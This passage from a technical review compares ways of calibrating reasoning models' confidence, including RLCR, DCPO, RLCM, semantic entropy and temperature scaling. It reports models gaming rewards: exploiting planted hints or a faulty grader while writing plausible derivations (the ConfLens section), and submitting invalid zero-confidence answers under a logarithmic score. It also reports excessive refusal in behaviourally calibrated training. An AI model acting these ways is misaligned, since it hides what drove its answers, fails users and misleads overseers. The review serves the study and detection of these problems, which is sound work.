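Voting itself gave most of the improvement. Weighting added 1.5 percentage points for RLCM and 0.4 for GRPO, and subtracted 0.8 for RLCR. RLCM leads GRPO by 2.5 points in the weighted vote, but it already led by 1.4 in the majority vote, which doesn't use confidence. Part of the gain from weighting may also come from breaking ties, which the majority vote settled at random. The differences are small and have no confidence intervals, so they are only modest evidence that RLCM's confidence is better for comparing attempts.

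Deferral, unlike voting, depends on the actual level of confidence. If a wrong answer costs $W$ and having a person check it costs $D$, returning the answer unchecked is cheaper when $(1-c)W < D$, or

$$c > 1 - \frac{D}{W}.$$

If a mistake costs ten times as much as a check, the system should defer every answer whose confidence $c$ is below 0.9. A predictor that reports 0.95 when the true chance is 0.80 would let through answers that a person should check. For a finished answer, $c$ should be answer confidence, not solvability.

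### Early confidence as a warning sign

High confidence at the start of a chain can mean that the question is easy, or that the model took its answer from somewhere other than its reasoning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, used this to detect shortcut reasoning, in which a model exploits a hint or a flaw in its training and then writes a plausible derivation. They created three kinds of shortcut in mathematics:

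- The prompt stated that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a particular number, which was the correct one.
- During reinforcement learning, each question's index number was its correct answer.
- During reinforcement learning, the grading program also accepted any answer divisible by 5.

For the two kinds of hint, a chain counted as a shortcut if the model answered correctly with the hint and wrongly without it. For the faulty grader, it counted as one if the answer passed the faulty version of the grader and failed the correct version.

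Their method, ConfLens, measures confidence after each step of the chain and computes the area under the resulting curve. With evenly spaced steps, this is roughly the average confidence. Confidences of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 average 0.45, while 0.9, 0.9, 0.95 and 1 average 0.94. The higher average suggests a shortcut. ConfLens works with several measures of confidence, including one they propose, DACS, which prompts the model for an answer at each step and uses the entropy of its next-token probabilities. Low entropy means high confidence. The table gives AUROC for telling shortcuts from ordinary reasoning in mathematics with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

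| Measure of confidence | Stated hint | Hidden hint | Faulty grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.748 | 0.947 | 0.100 |
| Agreement between sampled answers | 0.702 | 0.923 | 0.941 |
| Stated confidence | 0.763 | 0.406 | 0.475 |
| DACS | 0.784 | 0.874 | 0.904 |

A second table in the paper gives 0.928 for DACS with the faulty grader. Agreement between samples did about as well as DACS but took roughly ten times as long. Stated confidence was unreliable. GPT-4o, which read only the text of the chains, was less accurate than ConfLens at identifying shortcuts. Detection with DACS was weaker on programming questions, with AUROC between 0.637 and 0.774.

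The first row shows a limitation of using answerability to detect shortcuts. With the faulty grader, the shortcut led to wrong answers, so the probability of the correct answer was low in the chains the method was meant to flag. A predictor trained on correctness would probably fail too. Detecting shortcuts requires measuring how committed the model is to its answer, whether or not it is right.

The experiments used instruction-following models with 3 and 4 billion parameters and, in mathematics, only difficult problems. On easier questions, ordinary chains would also start with high confidence and cause false alarms. An early stopping rule would instead accept a shortcut answer almost immediately. An operator who suspects a particular hint can check more directly by removing it from the prompt and running the model again.

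## How the method compares with other ways of calibrating

Most alternatives to truncated chains estimate confidence once, for a finished answer, so they don't need to cut the reasoning short or force the model to answer early. Some, such as CALIBER, ConfTuner and CalibSFT, retrain the model to state its confidence. Others leave the model unchanged and use its token probabilities or repeated samples.

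### RLCR

In RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), the model writes its reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2.$$

Because of the squared error, the model gets the highest average reward for an answer when its stated confidence equals the probability $p$ that the answer is right. That average is $p^2$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 0.8 chance of being right gets 0.64 on average, and one with a 0.4 chance gets 0.16. Stating full confidence in the second answer would reduce its average reward to −0.20.

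Not every proper scoring rule encourages accuracy in this way. If the logarithmic score replaces the squared error, an honest answer with a 0.4 chance of being right receives −0.27 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 receives 0. The deliberately wrong answer gets the higher reward whenever the chance of being right is below about 0.65. *Beyond Binary Rewards* proves the general condition for preventing this, which is that at any given confidence, the penalty for a correct answer may exceed the penalty for a wrong one by no more than the reward for correctness.

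A small experiment confirmed that a model trained with the logarithmic score can sacrifice accuracy for calibration. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one, but it could also submit an invalid answer. With the logarithmic score, it learned to submit the invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration and 0% accuracy. With the squared error, it reached 34.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02. But on real HotpotQA questions, the logarithmic version didn't fail this way and was only slightly worse than the squared-error version.

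The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B. For HotpotQA, the training questions came with both, one or neither of the two paragraphs needed to answer them, so low confidence was often justified. The table compares RLCR with outcome-only reinforcement learning, alone and with two kinds of predictor added afterwards. The last column shows the average over six datasets that were not used in the HotpotQA training.

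| Method | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC | Other datasets ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only, stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Outcome-only plus linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Outcome-only plus 7B classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.21 |

RLCR's accuracy was within one percentage point of that of outcome-only training on both HotpotQA and mathematics. On HotpotQA, RLCR had a slightly lower ECE than the classifier, without running a second 7-billion-parameter model. In mathematics, they had the same ECE, but the classifier was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

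When the model was fine-tuned on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis before RLCR, its AUROC in mathematics rose to 0.78 and its ECE fell to 0.08. But its average accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, largely because it had started putting arbitrary numbers in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When the outcome-only model had to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without the analysis had an ECE of 0.09. RLCR helped less with Qwen3-8B, where ECE on HotpotQA was 0.23, compared with 0.36 for outcome-only training.

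### C2GSPG

C2GSPG (Confidence-Calibrated Group Sequence Policy Gradient) computes confidence from token probabilities rather than having the model state a number. Like ConfSFT, it uses their geometric mean, but over the whole response instead of a short answer. The training objective includes a term that regularises this confidence.

Over a long response, this confidence can vary only a little, because routine tokens outweigh the few where the model makes real choices. DEER has the same weakness on code. When Wang, Zuo and colleagues trained a model with C2GSPG, half of its confidences were above 0.86, but only 62% of its mathematics answers were correct.

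### DCPO

RLCR gives the whole response a single reward, so a badly chosen confidence can hide good reasoning. A correct answer with a stated confidence of 0.1 earns 0.19, barely more than the −0.01 for a wrong answer with the same confidence. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, propose DCPO (Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization), which avoids this by scoring the two parts of the response separately. The reasoning and the answer get the usual GRPO advantage for correctness. The tokens of the confidence get their own advantage, based on the reward

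$$R_{\text{conf}} = -\left|c - \left(\lambda g + (1-\lambda)y\right)\right|,$$

where $g$ is the share of the group's answers that are correct. With $\lambda = 0.5$, this is the same mixed target as CalibSFT's. If six of eight answers are correct, it is 0.875 for each correct answer and 0.375 for each wrong one.

Expected absolute error is lowest at the median target, which introduces a bias. If the model can't tell which of these eight answers are right, it minimises its expected error by always writing 0.875, although its chance of being right is 0.75. Ma and colleagues prove that separate training leads to calibrated confidence, but their proof requires a strictly proper scoring rule, and absolute error isn't one.

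They also argue that accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model. Correct responses tend to have higher confidence, so making them more common raises average confidence, while calibration requires lowering it. But they hold accuracy fixed when deriving how to improve calibration. Moving probability from wrong responses to correct ones raises accuracy at least as much as it raises average confidence, so it can't widen the gap between them. Any practical advantage of separate rewards more likely comes from cleaner training signals.

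DCPO did well in their tests with Qwen3-8B in its non-thinking mode. The results are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| GRPO plus classifier | 60.4% | 0.271 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| C2GSPG | 57.6% | 0.230 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO's main advantage over RLCR is its accuracy, which is 4.3 percentage points higher. Part of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy comes from requiring the model to state its confidence, since GRPO's accuracy also fell by three points under the same requirement. DCPO and RLCR have similar ECEs. In their study of CalibSFT, Wang, Luo and colleagues also found little difference in ECE between the two methods when they ran them without CalibSFT.

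Some of the calibration figures must be wrong or follow a different formula from the one in the paper. For GRPO with token probabilities, the part of the error due to overconfidence is 0.362, larger than the total ECE of 0.248. Ma and colleagues conclude from the classifier's poor result that reinforcement learning distorts the model's internal representations. Their classifier used statistics about the generated tokens, not hidden states, so it can't test this claim.

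Training the two parts one after the other worked less well in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. One version started from a model trained only for accuracy, then trained just the analysis and the confidence. It kept its accuracy, but its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. Training both parts together may therefore matter, though the two studies used different tasks and models.

### Behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning

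A user might instead tell the model how sure it must be before answering. If the required confidence is $t$, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above 0.75.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first put a random threshold in each training prompt. The model mostly ignored it and refused too often even at a threshold of zero. They then had the model state a confidence $p$ and calculated the reward it would have earned at every threshold, with the model answering whenever $p \ge t$. For this version, they rescaled the rewards to 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and $2t-1$ for abstaining. With all thresholds equally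 likely, the average reward for a correct answer is

$$\int_0^p 1\,dt + \int_p^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2p - p^2 = 1 - (1-p)^2.$$

For a wrong answer, it is $-p^2$. This is exactly RLCR's reward, so the results for this version are also evidence about RLCR.

They also tested a confidence estimate that is a by-product of PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older algorithm than GRPO. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from any point in the response. The critic's prediction at the end of the response serves as the confidence in the answer. The table gives a smoothed version of ECE for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, trained only on mathematics. BeyondAIME is a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems.

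| Confidence | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, stated | 0.450 | 0.632 | 0.821 |
| Outcome-only PPO, stated | 0.301 | 0.560 | – |
| Trained to state confidence | 0.077 | 0.177 | 0.459 |
| Critic | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.665 |

Accuracy in mathematics was no lower than with outcome-only PPO. The critic was better calibrated than trained stated confidence on AIME 2025 and BeyondAIME, but worse on AIME 2024, with an error of 0.070 against 0.032. Stated confidence also carried over better to the factual questions in SimpleQA. Its calibration error there matched Gemini 2.5 Pro's (0.451) but was much higher than Grok-4's (0.307), although Wu and colleagues describe it as on a par with both.

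Before the end of a response, the critic estimates the chance that the model's continuation will succeed, so it is a direct alternative to a probe trained on truncated chains. In the AIME examples, its estimate fell when the model noticed a contradiction rather than when it made the mistake that caused it. Either the critic couldn't recognise the mistake or the model usually recovered from such mistakes. Wu and colleagues don't measure the critic's calibration at these intermediate points.

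### Agreement between samples

Semantic entropy, like self-consistency, uses several sampled answers. It groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the group sizes, so scattered answers give a high value. It needs no training or answer key, but it requires sampling several answers to every question.

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, compared semantic entropy with stated confidence at different token budgets. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-32B 270 questions and controlled how long it thought by cutting it off at the limit or adding "Wait," to prolong its thinking. To measure semantic entropy, they had the model give ten answers without thinking. The table shows AUROC, with accuracy in brackets.

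| Method | Tokens per question | All questions | Facts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no thinking | 15 | 0.56 (39%) | 0.66 (51%) | 0.59 (27%) |
| Stated confidence after thinking | 223 | 0.72 (55%) | 0.84 (53%) | 0.73 (56%) |
| Semantic entropy | 218 | 0.88 (37%) | 0.89 (47%) | 0.86 (25%) |

With equal budgets, semantic entropy detected wrong answers better, but thinking produced far more right answers in mathematics. Stated confidence came close to semantic entropy on mathematics after about 3,500 tokens of thinking. The AUROC figures come from different sets of answers. Three-quarters of the mathematics answers given without thinking were wrong, and many may have been scattered guesses that are easy to detect.

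Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden estimate of its own accuracy and can estimate its uncertainty only by writing out alternatives. As evidence, they had GPT-4o-mini read the chains of thought and predict the answers. At 3,400 tokens, GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty detected errors about as well as the original model's stated confidence (AUROC 0.841 and 0.851). This shows that the text contains enough information to explain the stated confidence, but the hidden states may also contain some. The probes in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* suggest that they do, since they predicted success before the model had written anything.

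The ten answers in this test were short, but an agreement score from ten full chains of 4,000 tokens each would take 40,000 tokens per question. A trained probe adds almost no computation to that of a single chain, but it misses much of the information in repeated samples, as the results of Zollo and colleagues showed.

### Scoring prefixes without training

*STEP* cuts a chain after every step, as the truncation procedure does, but trains nothing. It works on questions with a fixed set of options. At each cut, it adds a request for the answer and reads the model's probabilities for the options in a single pass. If $q_i$ is the probability of the model's eventual answer at step $i$ of $T$, the best version of the score is

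$$\frac{\sum_i w_i q_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = e^{\beta i/T},$$

which gives later steps more weight. Suppose the eventual answer has probabilities of 0.25, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.95 at four cuts. Their plain average is 0.58, and with $\beta = 2$ the weighted average is 0.72.

On four multiple-choice datasets with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this score had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.84, compared with 0.54 to 0.59 for the entropy of the output tokens. Keeping the full probabilities helped, since a score that recorded only whether the eventual answer was the model's first choice at each step had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.79.

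The score measures how early and how firmly the model favoured its answer, so it would also be high for a wrong answer that the model favoured firmly from the start. It is not a calibrated probability, and the tests measured only how well it ranks answers. The formula uses the final answer, so the score isn't available until the chain ends, though a system could track the leading option instead.

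### RLCM against its rivals

Wang and colleagues trained copies of the same 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the same data, one each with RLCM, GRPO, RLCR and C2GSPG. The table gives accuracy and ECE averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, then ECE on each benchmark.

| Method | Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | MATH-500 | AMC | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
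| Original model | Probe | 0.543 | 0.101 | 0.132 | 0.067 | 0.059 | 0.095 | 0.155 |
| GRPO | Probe | 0.621 | 0.130 | 0.203 | 0.045 | 0.096 | 0.108 | 0.195 |
| RLCR | Stated | 0.610 | 0.189 | 0.065 | 0.111 | 0.205 | 0.243 | 0.321 |
| C2GSPG | Token probabilities | 0.618 | 0.232 | 0.087 | 0.075 | 0.235 | 0.334 | 0.427 |
| RLCM | Probe | 0.618 | 0.091 | 0.133 | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.061 | 0.123 |

RLCM has the lowest average ECE and nearly the highest accuracy, but it is the best-calibrated method only on the two AIME competitions. Its ECE on MATH-500 is twice RLCR's. GRPO with a probe is better calibrated on AMC, and so is the original model on OlympiadBench. RLCM's lead is clearer outside mathematics, with an ECE of 0.051 to 0.145 on coding, science and logic, compared with 0.218 to 0.562 for RLCR.

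RLCR's good result on MATH-500 may be due more to the benchmark's easy questions than to the method. Its figures imply an average confidence of about 0.95, close to its accuracy of 0.89. A model that is nearly always confident will look calibrated on easy questions. *Beyond Binary Rewards* describes the same effect on CommonsenseQA, where every method was right about 90% of the time and an outcome-only model with uniformly high confidence appeared well calibrated. AUROC would show whether RLCR's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones on MATH-500, but Wang and colleagues don't report it.

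The original model with a probe, which had no reinforcement learning, had the second-lowest average ECE. It was only 0.010 higher than RLCM's, although the model's accuracy was 7.5 percentage points lower. Much of RLCM's advantage over RLCR and C2GSPG may therefore come from using a probe rather than from the margin reward. Separating the two effects would require training a probe on the RLCR model or asking the GRPO model to state its confidence.

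GRPO and RLCM both use probes, but Wang and colleagues fitted GRPO's separately and probably on far fewer problems. They also ran RLCR with the same settings as the other methods, including six attempts per problem, whereas the RLCR experiments in *Beyond Binary Rewards* used 32 and left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Wang and colleagues' RLCR model got 37.6% of GPQA questions right, compared with 44.8% for the original model, so this run may have damaged abilities that RLCR would normally preserve.

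The paper also describes that run inconsistently. A histogram gives the RLCR model a mean confidence of 0.230, but the accuracy and ECE in the table imply a mean of about 0.80. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

In two other papers, RLCR is better calibrated than ordinary training with a predictor added. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports an ECE on HotpotQA of 0.03 for RLCR, 0.07 for the classifier and 0.10 for the probe. Ma and colleagues also found a lower ECE for RLCR than for GRPO with a classifier. Each team ran the competing methods itself and found its own best overall. The probe in *Beyond Binary Rewards* was linear and learned from one hard label per finished answer, while Wang and colleagues' probes had two layers and learned from soft labels at many cuts. A stronger probe with more informative labels could explain part of the reversal, but no study has compared RLCR with such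 a probe under the RLCR paper's own settings.

### Correcting the confidence afterwards

Temperature scaling is the cheapest method of all. It takes an existing confidence $c$, converts it to log-odds, divides by a constant $T$ and converts it back:

$$c' = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{c}{1-c}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. With $T = 2$, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.75 and a confidence of 0.60 becomes 0.55. A researcher chooses $T$ to minimise the loss on a few hundred graded answers. The order of the answers doesn't change, so neither does AUROC.

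A single temperature can't correct underconfidence on one dataset and overconfidence on another. The probe's average confidence for the GRPO model was about 0.69 on MATH-500, where accuracy was 0.89, and 0.57 on AIME 2025, where accuracy was 0.37. Raising 0.69 to 0.89 takes a temperature of about 0.38, which would also raise 0.57 to 0.67 and make the overconfidence on AIME worse. Park and colleagues had a similar difficulty with process reward models.

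RLCR's errors are easier to correct because it is overconfident on all five mathematics benchmarks. A related correction shifts the log-odds by a constant instead of dividing them. Subtracting 1 from the log-odds of RLCR's average confidence on each benchmark brings it within 0.01 of accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, and within 0.03 on average over the five. The calculation is optimistic because it uses the test results to choose the constant and ignores how confidence varies within a benchmark. But it shows that RLCM's lead in ECE over RLCR might shrink or disappear if both methods received the same correction. Wang and colleagues didn't include such a correction in their comparison.

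### Choosing a method

In the table, "answer key" means graded questions for training or fitting, and the last column covers only the experiments described in this section.

| Method | Answer key | Access to the model's internals | Extra samples | Retrains the model | Confidence during thinking | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCM | Yes | Hidden states | Forced answers, in training | Yes | Yes | 7B |
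| Probe on truncated chains | Yes | Hidden states | Forced answers, in training | No | Yes | 7B |
| RLCR | Yes | None | None | Yes | No | 8B |
| C2GSPG | Yes | Token probabilities | None | Yes | No | 8B |
| DCPO | Yes | None | None | Yes | No | 8B |
| Behaviourally calibrated, stated | Yes | None | None | Yes | No | 4B |
| PPO critic | Yes | Critic network | None | Yes | Yes, but calibration untested | 4B |
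| Semantic entropy | No | None | Ten answers to every question | No | No | 32B |
| Temperature scaling | Yes, a few hundred answers | None beyond the original confidence | None | No | If the original confidence does | 8B |
| *STEP* | No | Option probabilities | One short pass per step | No | Not as defined | 8B |

For a commercial model that returns only text, the practical options are to measure agreement between samples or to correct the model's stated confidence. Agreement suits questions where a mistake is serious enough to justify many samples, provided the model rarely repeats the same wrong answer. Correcting the stated confidence costs much less if the developer already has graded answers, but it won't help if that confidence ranks answers badly.

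A team training its own model for users who see only text can use RLCR, or DCPO if a small loss of accuracy would matter. CalibSFT improved both methods in tests by Wang, Luo and colleagues. A team that already trains with PPO should test the critic before building a separate predictor, especially when the questions resemble those in training.

Stopping a chain early requires a confidence estimate while the model is still thinking, which favours a probe trained on truncated chains. A sensible first step is to leave the model unchanged, collect forced answers from as many problems as possible and fit the probe to them. RLCM's extra training is worthwhile only if RLCM beats that probe when both are trained on the same number of problems. For multiple-choice questions without an answer key, *STEP* can help choose which finished answers to check first, but its score shouldn't be shown to users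 as a probability.
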